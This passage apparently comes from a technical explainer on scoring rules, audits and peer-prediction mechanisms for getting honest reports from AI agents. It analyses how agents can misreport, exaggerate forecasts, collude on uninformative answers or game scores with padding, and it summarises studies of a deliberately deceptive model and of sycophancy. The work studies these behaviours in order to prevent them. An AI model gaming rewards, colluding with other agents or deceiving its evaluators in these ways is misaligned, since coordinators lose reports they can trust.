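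Misreporting also made the selected agents less useful. In a second environment, six specialists diagnosed 50 database faults, and the platform chose two specialists whose diagnoses it would pursue. When the specialists reported whatever maximized their payoffs, the platform's choice met the benchmark's standard for success 62.7 percent of the time under an uncompensated Brier score and 90.7 percent under audited pivot scoring.

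Infrequent audits save money but make rewards much noisier. When the platform audited one report in ten, it audited nobody in more than half of the rounds. The variance of the rewards was 15.4 times its full-audit level in the web environment and 30.1 times in the database environment.

Part of this noise comes from the constant 1 in the score, which the audit rule turns into an occasional payment of 10. For an honest agent with q = 0.6, auditing one report in ten multiplies the variance of the score by about 550. Replacing the 1 with 0.25, which gives an agent that always reports 0.5 a score of zero, reduces that factor to about 10. The incentives stay the same because the constant doesn't depend on the report.

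The preprint tested only three models, and it described the payoffs to them without training them on the rewards. Its guarantee requires the platform to know and control every gain from selection, so it doesn't cover hidden gains such as influence outside the system. It also doesn't cover agents that change their work as well as their reports, or agents that collude. An agent's pivot charge depends on its rivals' reports, so a rival could reduce the charge by reporting less than it believes.

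### When only the best score wins

A designer can accidentally create a gain of this kind by giving a prize to the forecaster with the best score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another who believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20 percent chance of winning. She could raise that to 80 percent by reporting a probability above 0.9, because she would then win whenever the event happens.

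Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed this kind of rivalry in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007). In their model, forecasters who care about both their own scores and beating each other typically report probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Real competitors have responded to such incentives. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball results on the data-science site Kaggle, who modelled what his rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

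If the designer can pay everyone, it can reward relative performance without distorting the reports. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) proposes paying each forecaster the difference between its own score and the average of the others' scores. A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so it still does best by maximizing its own.

Making honesty optimal is harder when forecasters compete for a single prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can make honesty strictly optimal. They instead propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance can be one half plus half the difference between her score and her rival's, where a score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. The forecaster who believes 0.8 then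 expects a 50.5 percent chance of winning if she is honest and a 49.4 percent chance if she reports 0.95.

These odds barely favour the better forecaster on a single event. For many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues run a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chance that the most accurate forecaster wins the prize approaches 1 as the number of events grows. This also applies to a designer who keeps only the best-scoring agent, because being kept is then the prize.

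### When the forecast changes the outcome

Scoring rules usually assume that a forecast doesn't affect what it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to McCarthy in 1956. But a confident report on a project may attract staff and money that help it succeed.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's belief once it is public. They treat fixed points as the honest forecasts and show that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point.

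In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers who see the forecast decide whether to withdraw their money. Under their formula for the readers' response, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each prove accurate. But an AI that minimizes its expected Brier loss would report that a run is certain, which raises the chance of one to 94.6 percent. Its expected loss would then be 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 0.1. The AI gains nothing from the run itself, but its loss is lower because a near-certain event is easier to forecast.

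Much weaker influence also distorts reports. Suppose the chance that a project succeeds rises by 0.2 points for each point added to the report, and that the honest forecast is 0.7. The agent minimizes its expected Brier loss by reporting about 0.77, which raises the chance of success to only about 0.71. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for two outcomes, the gap between the Brier-optimal report and the resulting probability is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 0.5. In this example, the gap equals that limit, about 0.053.

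Changing the scoring rule helps only to a limited extent. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best report as close to honest as the designer likes, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on them might forecast poorly where accuracy matters less to the score. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a two-outcome model and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

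Changing the training method may work better. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, a forecaster reaches a fixed point if each update fits it to the outcomes of earlier forecasts and treats those outcomes as given. In the bank example, such a forecaster would settle at 0.1 if it started below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it started above. It has no incentive to cause a run, but its starting point can still determine whether one is likely.

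### Paying for effort

An agent may also gain by doing less work. So far the agent has known q without effort, but a real one may have to read documents or run tests to learn it. In the running example, the agent's expected Brier loss is 0.25 if it does no research and reports 0.5, and 0.167 if it learns q and reports it. Research therefore lowers its expected penalty by 0.083η per project, and the agent will do the research only if this reduction outweighs the effort. If the effort is equivalent to losing 0.2 units of reward, η has to be at least 2.4.

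Once the designer has subtracted B, any positive η makes an informed agent honest, but a small η may leave the agent with no reason to become informed. Leaving B in place makes ignorance more attractive. At η = 1, an agent that knows nothing can claim 0.6 for every project and win funding each time, which reduces the value of research from 0.083 to 0.075.

Papakonstantinou, Rogers and colleagues (2010), in *Mechanism Design for the Truthful Elicitation of Costly Probabilistic Estimates*, show how to set the payment when the buyer needs a forecast, of temperature for example, with a certain precision (1 divided by the variance of the forecast's error). The buyer multiplies a proper score by a factor chosen so that, at the required precision, a little more work would raise the agent's expected payment by exactly what the work would cost the agent. The buyer then adds a fixed amount so that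 the expected payment covers the agent's costs.

For example, suppose each unit of precision costs the agent 1 and the buyer wants a precision of 4. Under the log score, the required factor is 2 × 1 × 4 = 8. With this factor, the agent's expected payment at precision θ rises at a rate of 4/θ per unit of precision. This rate exceeds the cost of 1 until θ reaches 4, so the agent stops there.

The calculation requires knowing what the work costs. When only the agents know their costs, Papakonstantinou and colleagues first run an auction that gives them a reason to reveal those costs, then buy the forecast from the cheapest agent. Of the scoring rules they compare, the log score has the lowest average payment and the lowest variance. But its penalties are unlimited, so they recommend a related family of rules with finite penalties and a similar average payment.

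## Scoring agents against each other when no outcome is known

All the penalties described so far compare reports with outcomes, but some outcomes never become known, and others become known decades too late to use in training. Peer prediction instead scores agents' reports against each other. If two agents look at the same project, what one sees is evidence of what the other sees, so one agent's honest report helps predict the other's honest report.

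In a simpler version of the running example, each project is either strong or weak, with equal probability. Two agents assess each project separately, and each gets a private signal, "high" or "low", that is right 80 percent of the time. Their errors are independent. Each agent then reports "high" or "low", and nobody ever finds out whether the project was strong.

### Predicting a peer's report

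An agent that sees "high" believes the project is strong with probability 0.8. It therefore expects its peer to see "high" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An agent that sees "low" puts that probability at 0.32.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, base a payment on this difference. The designer knows the probabilities, so it can treat a report of "high" as a prediction that the peer will say "high" with probability 0.68, and a report of "low" as a prediction of 0.32. It then applies the log score to that prediction, using the peer's actual report as the outcome. Written as a reward, the expected score of an agent that has seen "high" and has an honest peer is

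- 0.68 ln 0.68 + 0.32 ln 0.32 = −0.627 if it says "high"
- 0.68 ln 0.32 + 0.32 ln 0.68 = −0.898 if it says "low".

Lying lowers an agent's expected score by 0.271 whether it saw "high" or "low", so honesty is an equilibrium. This can hold even when an agent gains from being believed. If the coordinator funds every project with a "high" report, an agent that saw "low" gains B = 0.04 by lying, but the loss in score outweighs this gain if the score's weight η is above 0.15. With only two possible reports, an agent can't keep that loss small by exaggerating slightly.

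Honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If both agents always say "high", each scores ln 0.68 = −0.386 on every project, which beats the −0.627 for honesty. Neither gains by switching, because saying "low" would then score −1.139. The coordinator learns nothing, and if it still trusts the reports, it funds every project. An agent with a stake in funding already has a reason to say "high" regardless of the truth, and this is also the highest-scoring way to collude.

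The agents don't have to plan this. Suppose a share c of potential peers always say "high" and the rest are honest. An agent that sees "low" then expects a "high" report with probability 0.32 + 0.68c. Once c passes about 26 percent, this probability exceeds one half and the agent scores better by saying "high" as well, which raises c further. The penalty for lying therefore depends on how the peers behave, which complicates any claim that a peer score makes reports costly signals.

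*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which covers language-model tools for research in economic theory, describes another way peer prediction can fail. One of its methods proposed using peer prediction to elicit honest grades, and an internal reviewer rejected the idea. The scheme compared each grade with a quantity that was, by construction, independent of what the grader had seen, so a constant report would do at least as well as an honest one.

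### Comparing agreement across projects

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) remove the reward for constant reports by using several projects. An agent earns 1 point if it agrees with its peer about a project they both assessed. It loses 1 point if its report on one project matches the peer's report on a different project. The subtraction cancels any agreement that doesn't depend on what the projects are like.

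| What the two agents do | Agreement, same project | Agreement, different projects | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always say "high" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One honest, one always says "high" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One honest, one swaps "high" and "low" | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Both swap "high" and "low" | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both say "high" if the proposal is long | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

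Two agents that both swap the labels score as high as two honest ones. This problem is fairly mild, because agents that share a language have little reason to settle on swapped labels, and a few known outcomes would reveal the swap.

The last row shows a more serious problem, under the assumption that half the proposals are long and length is unrelated to quality. Both agents report length instead of quality. They can see length without error, so they agree more often than honest agents do and score higher. A designer who sees only the reports can't tell whether the agents are agreeing about quality or about length.

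Shnayder and colleagues (2016) extended the method to questions with more than two possible reports. Their version rewards pairs of reports that occur together more often than they would by chance. No strategy then scores higher than honest reporting, and strategies that ignore the signal score strictly lower. But this guarantee covers only the signal the designer has in mind, so agents can still report some other signal that they share.

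The scores are also noisy. A single comparison gives a score of −1, 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.68, so an honest agent needs nearly 60 independent comparisons for its average to be two standard errors above zero.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, works with a single question and doesn't require the designer to know the prior probabilities. Each agent gives its own answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The agent then receives an information score and a prediction score. The information score is the logarithm of the ratio between the actual share giving the agent's answer and the geometric mean of the group's predictions of that share. The prediction score uses the log score to penalize the gap between the agent's predictions and the actual shares.

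Suppose a large group of honest agents assesses a strong project and 80 percent say "high". Those who saw "high" predicted that 68 percent would say so, and the others predicted 32 percent, which gives a geometric average of 58.5 percent. "High" is more common than the group expected, so it scores ln(0.80/0.585), or 0.313. "Low" is less common than expected and scores −0.621.

An agent that sees "high" doesn't know for certain that the project is strong, so its expected score is 0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 0.621 = 0.126 if it reports honestly and −0.434 if it lies. If everyone always says "high" and predicts that everyone else will, the information score is zero, so honest reporting scores better.

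That advantage disappears if the designer gives the two parts equal weight. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) note in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that the scores then sum to zero across the group whatever the agents report. In the example, honest agents gain 0.126 on their answers and lose the same amount on their predictions. An honest group therefore has no higher a total score than a group that says "high" every time, although an individual who lies among honest agents still loses.

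### Rewarding information about a peer

A more general approach rewards an agent for how much its report helps to predict a peer's report:

score = ln P(peer's report, given the agent's report) − ln P(peer's report).

For two honest agents, this averages 0.066, which is the −0.627 from Miller and colleagues' method minus the −0.693 that a prediction of 0.5 would earn. The average is the mutual information between the two reports. The data-processing inequality implies that an agent can't increase it by distorting or discarding what it saw, unless it has other information about the peer's report.

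Agents that always say "high" score zero, but only if the scorer takes this into account when computing the probabilities. A scorer who assumes honest reporting would use probabilities of 0.68 and 0.5 and give the colluding agents a score of ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.307, nearly five times the score of honest agents.

### Scoring probabilities

The original running example asks for probabilities, which are harder to score against peers. Penalizing an agent by the squared distance between its probability and its peer's gives it a reason to misreport, even if the peer is honest. An agent that sees "high" believes 0.8, but it expects its peer to report 0.8 with probability 0.68 and 0.2 otherwise. Its best report is the average, 0.608. If the peer adjusts its report in the same way, the agent's best report falls to 0.539. Further rounds of this reasoning move the best report toward 0.5 whatever the agent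 saw, so the reports eventually carry no information.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger et al., 2021) keeps the idea of scoring forecasters against each other but uses a better target. Forecasters predict the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters. Whether this works depends on how much the other group knows. If each member forecasts from their own signal alone, the group's median is 0.8 for a strong project and 0.2 for a weak one, so an agent that sees "high" should report 0.68. If the members first share what they know, their median approaches 1 or 0, and the agent's best report approaches its true belief of 0.8.

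Under reciprocal scoring, an agent still does best to leave out of its forecast any information that the other group lacks. If it alone knows that the project's chief engineer has resigned, using this only moves its forecast away from theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute nevertheless used reciprocal scoring in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where some questions ran to 2100, too long to wait for outcomes.

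*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) scores agents against a forecast made with more information than their own. Agents forecast one after another and see all the earlier forecasts. The market may end at random after any report, and the designer then pays everyone except the last few agents, using the final forecast in place of the outcome. Suppose an agent sees a "high" signal and reports 0.8. A later agent who trusts this report will forecast 0.94 after a "high" signal and 0.5 after a "low" one. The first agent thinks the later agent has a 0.68 chance of seeing "high", so it expects a forecast of 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5 ≈ 0.8. This matches its own belief, so it has no reason to report anything else.

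When agents are scored against the last forecast, honesty is provably an equilibrium, but not the one with the highest reward. If every agent reports 0.99 regardless of its signal, the log loss is 0.056, compared with about 0.500 for honest agents in this example.

Liu, Wang and Chen's surrogate scoring rules treat a peer's report as a noisy copy of the outcome and correct for the noise. Suppose an agent believes 0.9 and the designer uses a peer's "high" or "low", which is right 80 percent of the time, in place of the outcome. The agent expects "high" with probability 0.74, so an ordinary Brier penalty would lead it to report 0.74. The corrected penalty is

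- [0.8(1 − m)² − 0.2m²] / 0.6 after "high"
- [0.8m² − 0.2(1 − m)²] / 0.6 after "low".

An honest report of 0.9 has a penalty of −0.257 in the first case and 1.077 in the second. Its expected penalty is 0.09, the same as the Brier score gives with the real outcome, and 0.9 is still the best report. The correction raises the variance of this agent's penalty about sixfold.

The method also requires the peer's error rate, which Liu and colleagues estimate from patterns of agreement over many questions. If the designer assumes the peer is right 80 percent of the time and the true figure is 70, the agent's best report drops to 0.77. If the true figure is 90, the best report is 1. The method also assumes that the peer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, which is doubtful for two copies of the same language model.

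### Correcting forecasts without outcomes

A designer may not need to change an agent's incentives if they have a second forecaster that is less informed but better calibrated. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Song and colleagues (2026) use such a forecaster to correct a stronger one.

Ben always reports 0.45 and is calibrated. Cleo reports 0.9 for half of the events and 0.2 for the other half, which averages 0.55, so they can't both be calibrated. The smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction, measured by squared distance, lowers each of Cleo's forecasts by 0.1, to 0.8 and 0.1. Her calibration error falls from 0.02 to 0.01, even though her forecasts of 0.2 were already calibrated. Her Brier loss also falls by 0.01, whatever the success rates in her two groups, as long as they average 0.45.

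Kong and colleagues used base language models, which tend to be better calibrated, to correct the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. This substantially reduced Brier loss and expected calibration error. The method doesn't reward anyone for honesty, and someone still has to establish that the base model is calibrated.

### What each method needs

| Method | Agent reports | Knowledge required | Questions | Agents |
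|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a peer's report | Its signal | Designer knows the shared prior and signal accuracy | 1 | 2 |
| Agreement across projects | Its signal | Designer knows which reports tend to occur together | 3 or more | 2 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | An answer and a prediction of others' answers | Agents share a prior, which the designer needn't know | 1 | Many |
| Information about a peer | An answer | Scorer knows how the agents actually report | 1 | 2, plus the scorer |
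| Reciprocal scoring | A probability | Agents expect the other group to be well informed | 1 | 2 groups |
| Self-resolving market | A probability | Agents share a prior | 1 | A sequence |
| Surrogate scoring | A probability | Peer's error rates | Many, to estimate the error rates | Several |

All of these methods need each agent's information to be related to its peers'. Most of them also guarantee honest reporting only if the peers report honestly.

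### How people respond

Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams (2014) tested peer prediction in *Trick or Treat*, an online experiment in which groups of people played the game repeatedly. Players coordinated on reports unrelated to their signals. They didn't move towards honesty even in versions that removed some of the uninformative equilibria or made them less attractive. Without peer prediction, most players consistently told the truth, so the payments made the reports worse.

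The Bayesian Truth Serum has done better in surveys. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked more than 2,000 academic psychologists about questionable research practices. They told some of them that truthful answers would increase a donation to charity, by an amount the serum determined. In this group 1.7 percent admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6 percent in the control group. These psychologists answered once and couldn't learn what the others were doing, whereas Gao and colleagues' players could. They may also have been responding to the assurance that honesty would be rewarded, as Danz and colleagues' students seem to have done. An agent in training is closer to a player in the repeated game, because the same rule scores it thousands of times and training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well.

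### Checking a few outcomes instead

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that a designer who can check even a few cases should drop the peer scores. They worry that agents will coordinate on something easy to see and skip the real assessment, as in the last row of the agreement table.

Suppose the designer checks a random share p of the projects. On those, an agent scores 0.5 if its report matches the true quality and −0.5 if it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.3 for an honest agent and 0 for one that bases its report on the proposal's length. The designer scores the other projects by agreement across projects. If all the other agents go by length, an agent that switches to honest reporting expects 0 instead of 0.5 on each unchecked project. Switching raises its expected score only if 0.3p is greater than 0.5(1 − p),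 so the designer would have to check more than 62.5 percent of projects.

If the designer pays a fixed amount for unchecked projects, honesty earns an agent more at any p above zero, whatever the other agents do. If assessing a project properly takes effort equivalent to losing 0.015 in payment, the designer has to check just over 5 percent of projects. In this example, adding a peer score to the checks means the designer needs more than ten times as many checks.

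The argument doesn't help with questions that nobody can check. For those, a designer can at least test for shared cues by replacing the content of some proposals with filler of the same length. Honest agents' agreement score should drop to zero, while agents that rely on length will keep their score of 0.5. This test only detects cues that the designer thought to preserve.

### Training a deceptive model to be truthful

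Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply the information score to language models' written answers in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Several participant models answer the same question and take turns as source and target. The source is the participant whose answer is being evaluated, and a separate model, the expert, predicts the target's answer.

1. The expert reads three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers, then the new question and the source's answer to it.
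2. Qiu and colleagues compute the log probability that the expert assigns to the exact text of the target's answer.
3. They repeat this without showing the expert any of the source's answers.
4. The source's score is the first log probability minus the second.

A participant's total is the sum of these scores over all targets and experts. The expert only has to predict one answer from another. It isn't told the correct answer and doesn't have to judge whether an answer is good.

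The training test used 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas, including mathematics, law and medicine. Qiu and colleagues rewrote all the questions to require free-form responses and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was told to give convincing false answers. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about a sixtieth as many parameters.

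They first made a model deceptive by fine-tuning it on 50,000 false answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question. They used direct preference optimization, which makes the high-scoring answer more likely relative to the low-scoring one. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, and it worked better than training on pairs chosen by a language model that graded the answers directly, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters. Similar training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so the method repaired deliberate damage but did not improve accuracy in general.

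#### What the theorem covers

Qiu and colleagues prove that if the participants and experts share a prior, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff. Other equilibria can give the same expected payoffs, such as one in which all the participants swap labels in the same way.

A further theorem does not require the agents to share a prior. If their priors come from the same population and there are enough agents, nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by being dishonest. Guaranteeing an ε of 0.1 with 95 percent certainty requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts when there are four possible answers and both of the theorem's limits on variation in beliefs are set at 1. The training test had four participants and one expert. An ε of 0.1 is also larger than the 0.066 that an honest agent earns in the two-signal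 example.

The training also differed from the game in the theorem. Qiu and colleagues calculated the scores once, for a fixed set of answers, and the model then learned from the resulting pairs. It couldn't search for answers that exploited the expert by trying new ones and seeing how they scored. The result therefore shows that the scores ranked existing answers well enough to train a model, but not whether they would stay reliable if a model were optimizing them. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless take it as evidence of robustness to optimization pressure.

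The theorem also assumes that the expert interprets reports correctly whatever strategy the participants use. The expert in the test was a fixed model that could learn about the participants' habits only from the three examples in its prompt. If participants changed their habits together, the expert might keep rewarding them as if they were honest, as in the case where constant reports earned 0.307.

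#### Small experts and large groups of liars

In tests that only evaluated answers, the peer scores best distinguished honest models from deceptive ones when the expert was much smaller than the participants. Direct grading did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction worked at size ratios above 100. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a capable expert gains little from the source because it can work out the target's answer by itself. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

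The pattern reverses for large experts. This table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The correlation between peer scores and accuracy is low for single answers, partly because each answer is either right or wrong. Averaged by subject, it was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A designer who wants to score business or political forecasts should first test the method on similar questions with known answers.

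Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover a single agent deviating, not a group colluding. They also varied how many of four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher with two deceptive participants, but results were mixed with three. A participant that switched to deception on its own generally lowered its score with this smaller expert, whatever the others did. This is encouraging about individual incentives, but it doesn't help a designer whose agents all learn the same deception in training. Three of the four participants in the main training test were honest, so it didn't cover that case.

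They checked whether the scores merely reward similarity to an honest majority. Results were similar to those of the main evaluation in tests with models from different families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and with a model that ordinary training on human feedback had made misleading.

### Other training on peer scores

Mytsyk and colleagues used a peer score directly in reinforcement learning to try to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a model to change its answer to suit the user. The prompt contained a true-or-false question and the user's opinion about it. The model produced a group of responses, each with an answer and a prediction, from 0 to 100, of how often the group would answer "true". The Bayesian Truth Serum then scored each response against the rest of the group. The agents were therefore samples from a single model.

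After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from the user 4 percent of the time, down from 23 percent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent. These results matched those from training on the correct answers. This is a more direct test of a peer score as a reward than Qiu and colleagues' experiment, because their model could not learn from the scores during training and this one could.

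It's less clear that the theory explains the result. Mytsyk and colleagues compared four peer-prediction methods, all of which have an honest equilibrium. The original Bayesian Truth Serum and the Peer Truth Serum, which requires no predictions, reduced sycophancy, but two versions of the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, a method intended for small groups, did not. The two that worked give larger rewards for rarer answers, and Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that this matters more than the equilibrium.

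They also found that the effect disappeared when they dropped the prediction score, even though the information score is the part meant to make the answers honest. One possible reason is that each response's own prediction counts towards the group average. In a group of 16, a response that answers "true" could raise its information score by about 0.24 by predicting that 1 percent of the group would say "true" when it expected 50 percent. The prediction score removes the gain from such false predictions.

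In this set-up, an honest answer is one that reflects what the model already believes, so if most of its samples share a misconception, the serum may well reward it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2026) found that polling models gave no consistent gain in accuracy and could amplify shared errors. Mytsyk and colleagues cite this finding and chose a score based on surprise instead of agreement for this reason, but that score can't add knowledge that is missing from all the samples.

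In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer mathematics questions in turn. Each model saw the earlier answers, and the last answer served as the group's. The researchers measured how much each earlier answer raised the probability that the model that gave it would produce the group's answer. Average accuracy rose by 3.0, 2.2 and 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems.

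These gains provide little evidence about how well peer scores work as rewards, because here the score only sets the size of each training step. Each model trains on its own answer, which makes it more likely to repeat that answer. The step is larger when the answer was less informative about the group's answers. In the published formula, a score of 3 gives a weight of 0.27 and a score of −3 gives 0.73. The update therefore reinforces the least informative answers most, which is the opposite of rewarding informative ones. The models also trained on questions from the same benchmarks used to test them, though without the correct answers.

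Some related methods reward agreement or approval. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), several models judge another model's response, earn rewards for agreeing with each other, and steer that model towards the majority's verdict. In *Improving Large Vision and Language Models* (2025), models grade each other's answers from 1 to 5 on criteria such as correctness and helpfulness, and the average grade is the reward. This is peer grading rather than peer prediction, because the grades a model gives don't affect its own reward and so it has no incentive to grade honestly.

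### Manipulating the score

The model that estimates an information score limits how well the score resists manipulation. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested several scores on reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They rewrote these in ways that added no information, such as padding them, rephrasing them or making every claim more extreme, and checked whether the scores went up.

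| Scoring method | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) | Loss of information that the score missed (of 37) |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the reference text | 7 | 5 |
| Matching whole texts | 0 | 15 |
| Matching individual statements | 0 | 3 |
| Direct grading by four language models | 18 to 26 | 4 to 10 |

The log-probability score has the same form as Qiu and colleagues' score. Rephrasing a review was one of the manipulations that raised it, though only slightly, probably because the model can more easily relate a reorganized review to another review of the same paper.

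The matching scores work like agreement across projects. A language model judges whether a text fits a reference text about the same item and whether it fits one about an unrelated item, and the score subtracts the second judgment from the first. Padding and generic praise fit both references equally well, so they don't raise the score. The version that compares individual statements was the most reliable overall. Direct grading agreed best with human ratings but was one of the easiest scores to manipulate, so agreement with human ratings is not enough on its own for choosing a score.

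Xu and colleagues applied a fixed list of manipulations and didn't train any model against the scores. A model in training could find other manipulations, so Xu and colleagues recommend adding an adversary that searches for changes that raise the score without adding information. A designer can run such a search before training and use questions with known answers to check whether the higher-scoring texts are more accurate.

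## Scoring the group's forecast rather than each agent's

A coordinator with several agents often needs only one number, so a designer may average the agents' reports and score the average. But false reports such as 0.9 and 0.1 can have the same average as honest ones, so a good group score doesn't show that any member was honest. A shared score also gives each agent less reason to be honest.

### How a shared penalty weakens the incentive

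Suppose five agents assess the same project, and each gains B = 0.04 if its own report is at least 0.6, perhaps because the coordinator gives work to every agent that backs the project. The designer calculates a Brier penalty with η = 1 from the average report and applies the full penalty to every agent.

An agent that overstates its belief by d moves the average by only d/5. If the average would otherwise equal the agent's belief, this adds d²/25 to its expected penalty. The agent gains by exaggerating as long as d²/25 is less than 0.04, so the limit on d is 1. When the designer scores the agent separately, the limit is 0.2. A limit of 1 covers every possible belief, so even an agent that is certain the project will fail gains by reporting 0.6.

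The designer could restore the limit of 0.2 by raising η to 25, but a penalty that heavy would again make the rewards depend largely on luck.

The result is different if the agents' gain also depends on the average. Suppose the coordinator funds the project when the average is at least 0.6, and every agent then gains 0.04. Raising the average by D adds D² to each agent's penalty, so the limit on D is 0.2, as it was for a single agent. If the designer splits the penalty five ways, each agent's penalty rises by D²/5 and the limit increases to about 0.45.

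| What the agent gains from | What the designer scores | Added penalty for the agent | Largest profitable exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own report | Its own report | d² | 0.20 in its report |
| Its own report | The average, with each agent paying in full | d²/25 | 1.00 in its report |
| The average | The average, with each agent paying in full | D² | 0.20 in the average |
| The average | The average, with the penalty split five ways | D²/5 | 0.45 in the average |

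One agent can't always move the average far enough. If all five agents believe the probability is 0.5, one can raise the average to 0.6 by reporting 1. If they all believe it is 0.45, at least two have to exaggerate to reach 0.6.

These limits assume that the average would otherwise match the agent's belief. When it doesn't, an agent may misreport even if it gains nothing from funding. Suppose four agents report 0.6, and the fifth still believes 0.5 after considering their reports. If the fifth agent reported honestly, the average would be 0.58, but it can minimize its expected penalty by reporting 0.1, which makes the average 0.5.

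A shared score also discourages effort. If the other four agents already know q and report it, the fifth agent's research lowers the expected penalty on the average forecast by only 0.0033, compared with 0.083 under a separate score. If the effort is equivalent to losing 0.2 units of reward, η has to be 60 instead of 2.4 to make the research worthwhile.

### Why the average of calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated

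Even when agents are honest and calibrated, the average of their forecasts is usually miscalibrated. In the peer-prediction example, two agents each receive a private signal about whether a project is strong, and each signal is right 80 percent of the time. Each agent reports 0.8 after a "high" signal and 0.2 after a "low" one, so each is calibrated. Suppose the coordinator later learns which projects were strong.

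| Reports | Share of projects | Average report | Share that are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 34% | 0.80 | 94% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 32% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 34% | 0.20 | 6% |

When both agents report 0.8, the coordinator has two independent pieces of evidence that the project is strong, but the average is still 0.8, which is too close to 0.5. Averaging still reduces the Brier loss from 0.160 for one agent to 0.131, but replacing each average with the true share would reduce it to 0.118.

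Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, show that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if more than one of them gets some weight.

1. A calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome equals the forecast's own variance.
2. The covariance of the average with the outcome is therefore the mean of the two forecasts' variances.
3. The variance of the average is smaller than that mean by a quarter of the variance of the difference between the forecasts.
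4. The average can be calibrated only if its covariance with the outcome equals its variance, which requires the two forecasts never to differ.

In the example, the covariance is 0.090 and the variance of the average is 0.061, so the share of strong projects changes by about 1.5 points for every point the average changes. The gap grows as forecasters disagree more. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* likewise describes how averages become more underconfident as a crowd becomes more diverse, and it proposes discarding the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging.

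Ranjan and Gneiting correct the average by transforming it with the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, which has two adjustable parameters, α and β. As *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains, the average doesn't change if both parameters are 1. If they are equal and greater than 1, averages above 0.5 rise and averages below it fall. With both set to 3, an average x becomes 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵, which turns 0.8 into 0.942 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. This almost exactly corrects the averages in the table.

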